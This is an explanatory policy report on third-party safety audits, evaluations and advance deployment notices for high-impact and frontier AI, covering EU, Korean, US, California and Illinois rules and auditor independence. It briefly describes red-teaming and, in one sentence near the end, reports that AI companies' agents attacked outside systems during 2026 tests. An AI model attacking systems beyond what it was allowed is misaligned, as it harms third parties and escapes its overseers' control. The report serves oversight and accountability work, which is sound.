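# Third-party safety audits and advance notice of deployment for high-impact AI systems

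## What audits and advance notices are, and which AI systems they cover

In a third-party safety audit, an auditor independent of the company behind an AI system examines the system and usually the company too. The auditor compares the company's claims and practices with stated criteria and gives a reasoned conclusion. In an advance notice of deployment, a company tells a regulator that it is about to put a model into use. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed both tools for high-impact AI systems, meaning systems whose failure or misuse could seriously harm many people or their rights. Each law has its own test for which systems count.

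Audits and advance notices both respond to the same problem. The company that trains a model, its developer, holds most of the evidence about it, such as test results, training records and reports from its safety staff, but also gains from releasing it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for a private auditing profession in AI, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find two weaknesses in self-assessment. First, even without commercial pressure, developers cannot foresee everything their systems will do in the outside world, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Second, commercial pressure may force a safety team to narrow its checks or sign off early to meet a launch date.

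Publishing more information about an AI system only partly helps outsiders judge its safety. Some details, such as how a developer thinks a biological attack might unfold, are dangerous to publish, and others take an expert to interpret. A developer may also use a model internally without releasing it, which leaves outsiders with no product to test. Outside researchers therefore often lack the access they need to assess a model, and the developer, which has that access, isn't independent. An audit is meant to give the access to an independent reviewer. Advance notice addresses the narrower problem of timing, since without it a regulator may learn of a model on the same day as the public.

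There is some evidence that outsiders with access find safety problems. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found such problems before release, and developers then fixed them. But companies have much of the relevant technical expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reasoning behind California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies some means of checking it.

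### Audit, evaluation, red-teaming and certification

People in the field use these words loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for a whole family of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a model. An example helps to separate them. Suppose a developer is about to release a general-purpose model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. (The example is not far-fetched: Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws.)

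An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might set up fifty simulated company networks, have the model try to take over each one, and count how often it succeeds. That count doesn't establish whether a result such as 30 out of 50 is too high.

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers. For example, they might pose as criminals and try to trick the finished product, with its safeguards on, into planning a real break-in. They then list the tricks that worked. If none worked, that is weak evidence of safety, because a more patient attacker might have found one that did.

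Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard, usually for a fixed period. The developer in the example might hold a certificate under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. A buyer could use it to help assess the risk of somebody stealing the model, but not how well the model can hack.

An audit is broader than any of these and may use all of them. Suppose the developer has promised in its safety framework, its published rules for judging and reducing severe risks, not to release a model with this much hacking ability until the safeguards block nearly all harmful requests. An auditor would read the test logs, rerun some of the tests, check that the tested version is the one about to be released, and interview the people who signed off. Brundage and colleagues divide this work into verification, which means checking whether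 a particular claim is true, and evaluation of systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit's assurance level, or how much confidence the result deserves, depends on the auditor's access, time and methods.

A favourable audit does not establish that the model is safe. If a company's framework contains only a promise to think about safety before release, an audit against that framework can confirm only that the company did so. To address this, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors also assess companies against laws and industry best practice.

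The distinction between auditing and evaluating has legal consequences. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the EU AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that signatories must engage independent outside evaluators for a new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. This requires them to have the model tested, but not to have the company audited.

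### From publication to licensing

Governments can give outsiders more or less power over a release. The table lists the options from most to least freedom for the developer.

| Step | What the developer must do | Who must act to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Publish its safety framework or test results | The developer itself; officials have no decision to make before release |
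| Notification | Tell the regulator before deployment | The regulator, before the launch date, using a power it holds under some other rule |
| Notification with a waiting period | Tell the regulator, then wait a fixed time | The regulator, by objecting before the time runs out |
| Pre-market approval | Submit evidence and wait for a decision | Nobody; the model stays off the market until the regulator agrees |
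| Licensing | Hold a licence to develop or deploy such models at all | Nobody, if the developer has no licence; otherwise the regulator, by suspending it |

The largest change is from a waiting period to pre-market approval, because it reverses what happens when the regulator doesn't respond. If the regulator is short of staff and nobody reads the file on the hacking model, the developer can still release the model once a waiting period ends. Under pre-market approval, the developer can't release it, and a harmless model whose file also went unread would be blocked too. Licensing differs from approval mainly in that it covers a company or an activity rather than a single product.

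Audits have no fixed place in this order, because a developer can publish an auditor's report, attach it to a notice, or submit it as evidence for an approval. An auditor cannot stop a release on its own, even with a damning report. The developer, a regulator, an insurer or a large customer has to act on the findings.

### The legal tests

Some laws cover AI systems based on their use, while others cover models based on the computing power used to train them and, in some cases, the developer's revenue.

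South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers AI systems partly according to their use. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines "high-impact AI" as a system that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operates in a listed area. The list includes energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis for criminal investigations, hiring and loan decisions, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren.

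The science ministry then narrowed the category considerably with a guideline that largely excludes systems that leave a human involved in the decision (Park 2026, *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act*). The ministry said that few uses currently qualify other than highly automated cars (level 4 and above). In January 2026 the government said that no domestic service yet fell into the category, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Penalties are also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* notes that the ministry is generally deferring fines for at least a year.

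US federal guidance uses "high-impact" in a different sense. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern how federal agencies use AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, and stop using the system if it does not meet the requirements, though the agency's chief AI officer can waive particular ones. These duties fall on the agency and affect a developer only when it supplies the agency.

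The EU AI Act uses the term "high-risk", and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two ways a system can qualify. The first covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second covers AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law. The rules for stand-alone systems were due in August 2026 and those for AI inside products in August 2027, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every system in the listed fields is high-risk.

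For frontier models the usual test is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. The total is easy to confuse with a speed. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean threshold in operations per second, but the Act refers to a cumulative amount. A common approximation for a standard language model is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

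Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. California's threshold is 10^26, so a model trained with an amount of compute between the two exceeds only the EU's. According to Kodama and Chen, California places stricter duties on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. South Korea also has a 10^26 test, which is separate from its "high-impact" category. It applies only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and could have broad and significant effects on life, safety or rights.

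Compute is a practical basis for deciding which models to cover. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that regulators can measure and verify it and that developers can estimate it before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Brundage and colleagues add that a threshold on pre-training, the initial phase of learning from large datasets, leaves out later reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses while answering. They instead define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. This definition tracks capability more closely, but developers would find it harder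 to know in advance whether the rules apply.

### A hiring tool and a general-purpose model

Software that reads job applications and recommends whom to reject may run on a model far too small to reach any compute threshold. Under the EU Act, it will still normally be high-risk from December 2027, and both the company that supplies it and the employer that uses it will have duties towards applicants. South Korea's guideline covers only fully automated hiring, so the tool may not be covered if a recruiter makes the final decision. Even where the Korean Act does apply, Park shows that the ministry's reading oddly treats the hiring company as the protected "user" and leaves the rejected applicant with little beyond a non-binding impact assessment.

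In the US, whether an AI hiring tool counts as high-impact depends on how officials use it. Kupor (2026), the director of the government's personnel office, accepts in the memorandum *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that OMB guidance presumes such tools to be high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official reviews the application documents and reaches an independent decision on them. If officials merely ratify the software's recommendations, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure. The same program could therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another, so an auditor would have to study how people use it as well as its code.

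Now take the hacking model again, and suppose that training took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the developer earns $2 billion a year.

| Test | Hiring tool | General-purpose model with strong hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| EU "high-risk" | Normally yes, from December 2027 | Not by itself |
| South Korea "high-impact" | Only if hiring is fully automated | Not by itself |
| US federal "high-impact" | Only in a federal agency, and only if the output is a principal basis for the decision | Only once an agency uses it for such a decision |
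| EU, 10^25 operations | No | Yes |
| South Korea, 10^26 plus two further conditions | No | Very likely |
| California, 10^26 and $500 million | No | Yes, in the stricter tier |

The two kinds of test mostly cover different systems. Both apply when someone builds a hiring tool on top of a large model, and the model's developer and the tool's supplier then have separate duties. In South Korea, a single system can meet both tests and carry both sets of duties, as the Stimson Center notes.

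Some dangerous systems may fall outside every row. A small model built only to attack networks could be trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations and never make a decision about anybody's job or loan. Brundage and colleagues concede that their performance-based definition has the same gap, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular dangerous abilities.

### Legislation up to 2026

The 10^26 figure entered US policy in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. California's SB 1047 adopted it in 2024. The version the state senate passed that May also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, which would have kept the law from going out of date as training became more efficient. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this clause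 with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would instead have exempted large models as computing grew cheaper. SB 1047 would also have required yearly third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting among other things that it selected models by cost and size rather than by where people used them.

Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It has no audit requirement. Kodama and Chen summarise its main duties:

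- A large developer, one above the $500 million line, must publish a safety framework covering, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and protects its models from theft.
- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
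- A large developer must send the same office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- Developers may not retaliate against staff working on risk who report a substantial danger.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so the framework is binding even though the developer writes it. But the law provides no routine way to check whether the developer has complied. Without an auditor, discovering a breach depends largely on a whistleblower or an incident revealing it.

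New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but allows only 72 hours for incident reports and demands a more detailed framework. The legislature originally passed a version that also required audits. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), a report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which favours such audits, that requirement was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

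Policy changed direction in 2026. In July, Illinois enacted a law that requires the leading developers to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2028, and California's legislators took up the subject of auditors again. By September, the Center for Democracy and Technology had surveyed US proposals for outside assessment, including state and federal bills, executive actions and the industry's own schemes.

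## Choosing, appointing and paying the auditor

Before an audit can begin, somebody has to choose the auditor, pay it, check its competence, set its term and exclude anyone too close to the developer. Lawmakers may also offer developers a benefit for passing. These decisions affect how honestly the auditor is likely to report, because it usually depends on the company it examines for money, access or both. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that evaluators told California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

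Four arrangements were in use or under discussion in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Measures and their status |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hires an auditor | The developer | Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: signed 6 July 2026, audits from 2028 |
| Government licenses or registers private auditors | Usually the developer, from those the government allows to practise | California's AB 1405 and SB 813: signed September 2026. Great American AI Act: federal discussion draft. FRONTIER Act: federal proposal. New York's S10373: pending |
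| The state assigns evaluators to developers | The state | California's AB 1: introduced 7 December 2026 |
| A public body does the work | Nobody; the body uses its own staff | UK AISI and CAISI: already testing models |

### Who selects the auditor

The Illinois Act, the first US state law to require audits of frontier developers, lets each developer choose its own auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a step beyond relying on developers' own documents. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Act uses the same thresholds for large developers as California's SB 53, which are more than 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer,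 whichever is later.

Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, and frontier AI has no settled equivalent of those standards. The auditor must also have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that has brought in such people could qualify. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's result.

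No state body approves the developer's choice of auditor. The audit provisions include no maximum term, no cooling-off period for staff who move between auditor and developer, and no explicit rule on whether the auditor may sell the developer other services. A large consulting contract might count as a "financial interest", but the bill doesn't define that phrase.

The developer must provide all materials that the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act. But it may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions make sense for a document describing how to get around a model's safeguards, but an auditor who can't take notes may later struggle to defend a critical finding.

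The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and reporting rules. The report must explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

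Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

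The engrossed bill lets officials request the report only "with redactions", but it also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests. The drafters seem to have expected that officials might obtain one another way, perhaps through a lawsuit. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, was clearer because it would have given the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex.

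An Illinois developer therefore chooses its own auditor and makes the first decision about how much of the result officials can read. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to have an audit. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

California's AB 1 would instead have the state assign embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with continuing access. According to *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, this requirement would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. A spending test can cover a well-funded laboratory that has little or nothing to sell yet, which a revenue test would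 miss. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), a commentary that strongly endorses the bill, AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) lists California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, among AB 1's sponsors, and Mowshowitz notes that the Assembly's speaker is a co-author. The bill would also give the state emergency powers over models, which the later section on what regulators can do covers. The legislature can take up the bill when it returns in January, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Governor Newsom is in his last weeks in office, so a successor would decide whether to sign it.

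When the state assigns evaluators, a developer can't shop around for a lenient one, but evaluators can still become too friendly with the staff they work beside. US bank supervisors have had this problem. Their examiners work inside the largest banks for long periods, and a confidential 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a finance professor, found that examiners were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. Rotating embedded evaluators between developers would help, as would having them report to a manager who works elsewhere.

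Public bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI avoid the appointment problem by using their own staff. They don't need developers' fees, and they can combine their tests with classified information about biological or cyber threats that a private firm might never see. But they mainly evaluate models rather than audit companies, and they depend on politicians for their budgets and priorities. In 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI and shifted its mission towards national security and American competitiveness.

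A public tester may also need the developer's goodwill. If it gets access only by agreement, it has the same reason to be careful as the evaluators who spoke to Bauer-Kahan. The EU AI Act removes that dependence by giving the European Commission the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, and fine a developer that refuses.

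### Who pays

If the developer pays the auditor and can replace it, the auditor has a reason to please the developer. There is good experimental evidence from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat that this can corrupt an audit, and that changing the arrangement can largely fix the problem. Certain industrial plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid an auditor certified by the state's pollution regulator.

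Working with that regulator, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for a new system. The other 240 carried on hiring and paying their own auditors. For the 233 plants, the researchers made several changes:

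- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too were more truthful about the plants in the new one, which suggests that the problem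 was the incentives rather than a few dishonest firms.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator once it had accurate numbers.

The incentive to please clients is probably stronger in frontier AI. An auditor with two AI developers as clients loses half its business if one leaves, while an auditor with twenty factories loses only a twentieth. The international code of ethics for accountants requires extra safeguards if one publicly important client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. A specialist firm that audited six AI developers and did nothing else would get about 17% of its fees from each on average, so it could exceed that threshold even if those six were the entire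 market.

The remedy is harder to copy for AI. Random assignment would still work with a handful of developers, since an auditor that can't win or lose a client through its report has less reason to soften its findings. But the experiment introduced most of its changes together, so nobody knows how much random assignment would have achieved alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, and they are only partly possible in AI. A second team could rerun an auditor's tests of whether a model can break into fifty simulated networks, but it would be harder to check again whether a safety team has enough authority to delay a launch.

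Duflo and colleagues could also detect cheating from the pattern across hundreds of plants, but five or six developers are too few to show such a pattern. AI developers can also reward an auditor in ways a dye factory can't, such as with highly paid jobs or early access to models for research. The plants cut their pollution because the regulator could read the results and act on them. Illinois officials may see only redacted reports, so better auditing there might not change developers' behaviour as much.

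Paying auditors centrally would be fairly easy. Levi and colleagues note that the Illinois emergency management agency can already charge large developers fees that divide the cost of running the Act among them. Legislators could extend those fees to pay for the audits. Developers would bear the same cost, but none could reward or punish an auditor by changing the auditor's fee. That fee would need to be high enough for the work expected, or auditors would do less thorough work to make a profit, whoever paid them.

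### Who licenses the auditor

Under California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit checks the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law.

To register, an auditor mainly has to give the agency its contact details, any accreditations, the California laws under which it works, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard procedure. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. The law requires auditors to be competent and independent, but they don't have to prove this to the agency before registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove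 an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own profession's rules.

California's registry may have little to do with frontier models at first, because SB 53 doesn't require audits. An Illinois audit of a San Francisco developer would apparently fall outside the registry too, because it would check compliance with Illinois law. The registry will matter more for frontier developers if California later makes audits compulsory.

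SB 813, the other California law, concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to audit AI developers. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, it creates a voluntary framework under the same agency from 1 January 2027, so developers can choose whether to use an IVO. The framework sets requirements for IVOs' expertise, methods and independence, and includes working groups to help identify safety standards.

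The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would go further. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee IVOs, and would require large frontier developers to hire one. Developers would therefore still choose their auditor, but only from licensed firms. Newsweek reports that the draft would also override state and local laws on AI model development for three years, which could displace Illinois's audits and parts of AB 1. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December, and a new Congress begins on 3 January.

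The proposed federal FRONTIER Act and New York's S10373 would likewise use private auditors under government licensing or registration. Each bill will lapse if its legislature doesn't pass it before the new term begins in January 2027. A 2026 Virginia law, SB 384, requires state officials to study whether an IVO scheme would be feasible.

Licensing can exclude incompetent auditors but doesn't ensure that the rest are honest, so somebody also has to check their work. Gujarat's regulator had certified the auditors who passed so many plants that were over the pollution limit.

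For decades, US accounting firms largely reviewed one another. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board, and its inspectors choose some of their audits and review the working papers. The law called for inspecting firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for the board, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects.

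PCAOB inspectors still find many poor audits. In about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, they found at least one place where the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, so these figures overstate the problem across the profession. But these are experienced firms working to detailed standards, and new AI auditors are unlikely to do better if nobody checks their work. California's agency can investigate complaints, but AB 1405 doesn't set up routine inspections like the PCAOB's.

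### How long the auditor serves and which ties disqualify it

An auditor can be tied to its client in several ways at once, as Arthur Andersen was to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen had also taken over some of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Andersen staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and several of Enron's finance executives had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's own standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the account.

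The need for a good reputation does not always keep an auditor honest, though some people argue that it will. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had a great deal of reputation to lose. It lost that reputation over its audits of Enron, and stopped auditing listed companies in 2002. That may have frightened other auditors, but it came too late to protect Enron's shareholders and employees.

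Sarbanes-Oxley barred auditors from selling many other services, including bookkeeping and internal auditing, to the companies they audit. It moved the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. The lead partner has to leave an account after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit within the past year.

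AB 1405 has similar rules. Auditors can't examine systems that they helped to build or run. They can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the developer during the previous 12 months. People working on an audit can't look for a job with the developer while the audit is under way. Legislators weakened this last rule, which in earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an evaluator could sign a favourable report and immediately start negotiating for a job with the developer.

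A longer ban would be hard on auditors in such a small field, where people often change jobs. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and the report discloses them. But rules that excluded everyone who has worked at a developer, or is likely to, might exclude most of the best-qualified people. It may be more practical to focus the rules on those who lead an audit or sign the audit report.

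Staff moves between auditors and their overseers can also weaken oversight. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator. Among other things, its staff had obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees, and then revised the paperwork for those audits. An AI auditor could similarly revise its records if it knew in advance which tests a regulator planned to repeat.

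Lawmakers have paid less attention to how long an auditor should serve. Illinois requires a developer to retain an auditor every year, so the developer could switch auditors after each unwelcome report. An auditor that stays for many years learns the developer's systems, but it also gets used to them and may not want to admit it missed something earlier. For financial audits, the EU generally makes listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, while the US requires only the senior partners on the audit to rotate.

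For AI, a fixed, non-renewable term of perhaps three years would be a reasonable compromise. The auditor would have time to learn how the developer works, and no prospect of reappointment to influence its findings. This would only help if the developer needed the regulator's consent to dismiss the auditor early. It would also require several competent auditors, since each developer would need a new one at the end of every term.

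### What a developer gains by passing

Under the Illinois Act, a developer gets no formal reward for a good report, although it may reassure customers and insurers. Some proposals have offered much more. According to *SB 813*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2025 version of that bill, the bill would have shielded developers from claims for personal injury and property damage if the AI system held a private body's certification when the harm occurred. The attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies, and the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one.

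The argument for such a shield is that a company might volunteer for a demanding audit if passing it removed the risk of a billion-dollar lawsuit. But the shield also makes a favourable result far more valuable to the company, which increases the pressure on the auditor to give one. If the auditor makes a mistake, the injured person may have nobody to sue. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which normally disagree about liability, both opposed the bill.

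By June 2026, legislators had turned the bill into a proposal for a state commission on AI standards and safety, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) shows. McNerney's summary of the final law doesn't mention a liability shield.

A court could treat a good audit as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, while still letting the injured person argue otherwise. An insurer could charge the developer less. These rewards are milder than full protection from lawsuits, but they give developers some reason to seek an audit without making liability depend entirely on one auditor's approval. If lawmakers do want to offer full protection, they have a stronger case for making the state choose the auditor and for inspecting the auditor's work.

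### The shortage of qualified auditors

All of these arrangements need people who understand frontier models, can test them properly and don't work for a developer, and there are few such people. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois timetable leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise its audits will require. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Demand for independent evaluators is also growing without legislation. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the chief executives of leading AI companies committed to independent evaluations after their agents attacked outside systems during tests in 2026.

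The number of auditors needed may be small. If each audit takes ten specialists four months and six developers each need one audit a year, the work comes to 20 specialist-years annually. That is a lot for a field this size, but it isn't impossible to train or recruit enough people. The harder problem is that developers want the same people and can usually pay them more.

One option is to wait, and Illinois and California have delayed their rules until 2028 and 2029. Waiting helps only if auditors get some practice in the meantime. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, which would give both developer and auditor experience. But a developer could also try several auditors and keep the most lenient, so a regulator might reasonably ask which firms had done trial audits and why the developer hadn't kept the others.

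Another response is to mix professions. Accountants know how to gather evidence, document it and manage conflicts of interest, and AI specialists know what to test. The Illinois competence rule allows an accounting firm to bring in specialists, and California gives accountants an easier route onto its register. The danger is that a large firm could sign the audit and run a well-organised review of the paperwork while one or two overstretched contractors do all the technical work. AB 1405 requires an audit team as a whole to have the expertise the audit needs, but a licensed accounting firm can satisfy this rule by following its own profession's standards, which include a general duty of competence.

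States could also share audits. If Illinois, New York and the federal government each required a separate one, the same few specialists would check the same facts three times. The engrossed Illinois bill lets a developer comply through federal rules instead, only if those rules require audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

Governments could train evaluators through bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI, though many trainees would probably leave for private firms or developers. Standards would make the work easier to teach. Lost Coast Outpost reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 in favour of standards for independent evaluators.

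AI could do some of the audit work, such as searching test logs or repeating evaluations. But the best tools for this come from the companies under audit. An auditor that uses a developer's model to review that developer should at least repeat important parts of the work with a model from another developer.

If there aren't enough good auditors, it would be better to do fewer or narrower audits well than to accept weak auditors for all of them. A poor audit costs money and can mislead people into thinking a model has been properly checked.

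### Signs of a compromised appointment

No single item on this list proves that an auditor is biased, and some are hard to avoid in such a small market, but several together should make a reader doubt the result.

- The developer chose the auditor after seeing draft conclusions or trial audits from several firms.
- It can dismiss the auditor, or decline to reappoint it, without explaining why to anyone outside the company.
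- One developer provides more than about 15% of the auditor's income, counting consulting, grants and free computing power as well as audit fees.
- The fee is too low to pay for the testing that the contract describes.
- Any payment, bonus or future contract depends on a favourable result or on meeting the launch date.
- The auditor helped to write the safety framework, build the safeguards or design the tests that it is now judging.
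- The lead auditor recently worked for the developer, or is free to join it as soon as the audit ends.
- The auditor needs the developer's goodwill for something else, such as early access to models for its own research.
- The managers responsible for the launch appointed the auditor and receive its report before the board does.
- A critical member of the audit team left the job partway through, and nobody has explained why.
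- The developer can edit the report or redact it without any official being able to read the original.
- Passing brings a large legal benefit, but no regulator ever re-examines the auditor's work.

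## Setting the scope of an audit

The developer and the auditor have to agree on a scope, a written statement of what the audit examines, which criteria it uses, what period it covers and what access the auditor gets. An honest and competent auditor can report that a chat product passed its tests while the company internally runs a more dangerous version of the same model that the audit did not examine. Readers can miss this gap because they tend to assume that an audit covered whatever worries them.

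### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An audit of a frontier developer might try to answer any of these questions:

1. Did the developer follow its own safety framework?
2. Is the framework adequate, so that a developer following it would keep the risk acceptably low?
3. Is this particular model safe enough to release?

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, call a check of whether a developer follows its own safety framework a compliance review, and a check of whether the framework is good enough an adequacy review. Compliance is the easiest to audit because the developer has already written the rules. But frameworks are often vague, so a reviewer may first have to turn each promise into a list of specific steps and then look for evidence of each one.

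Take the model with strong hacking ability again. Suppose its developer's framework allows release once the safeguards block at least 95% of harmful requests in a standard test. The auditor reruns the test and finds that they block 97%, so the developer has followed its framework. But an attacker can rephrase a request and try again. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

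1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95

Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer might ban the attacker's account long before the hundredth attempt, so the true figure could be different. The developer complied with the framework, but the framework doesn't require anyone to find out the true figure and is probably inadequate.

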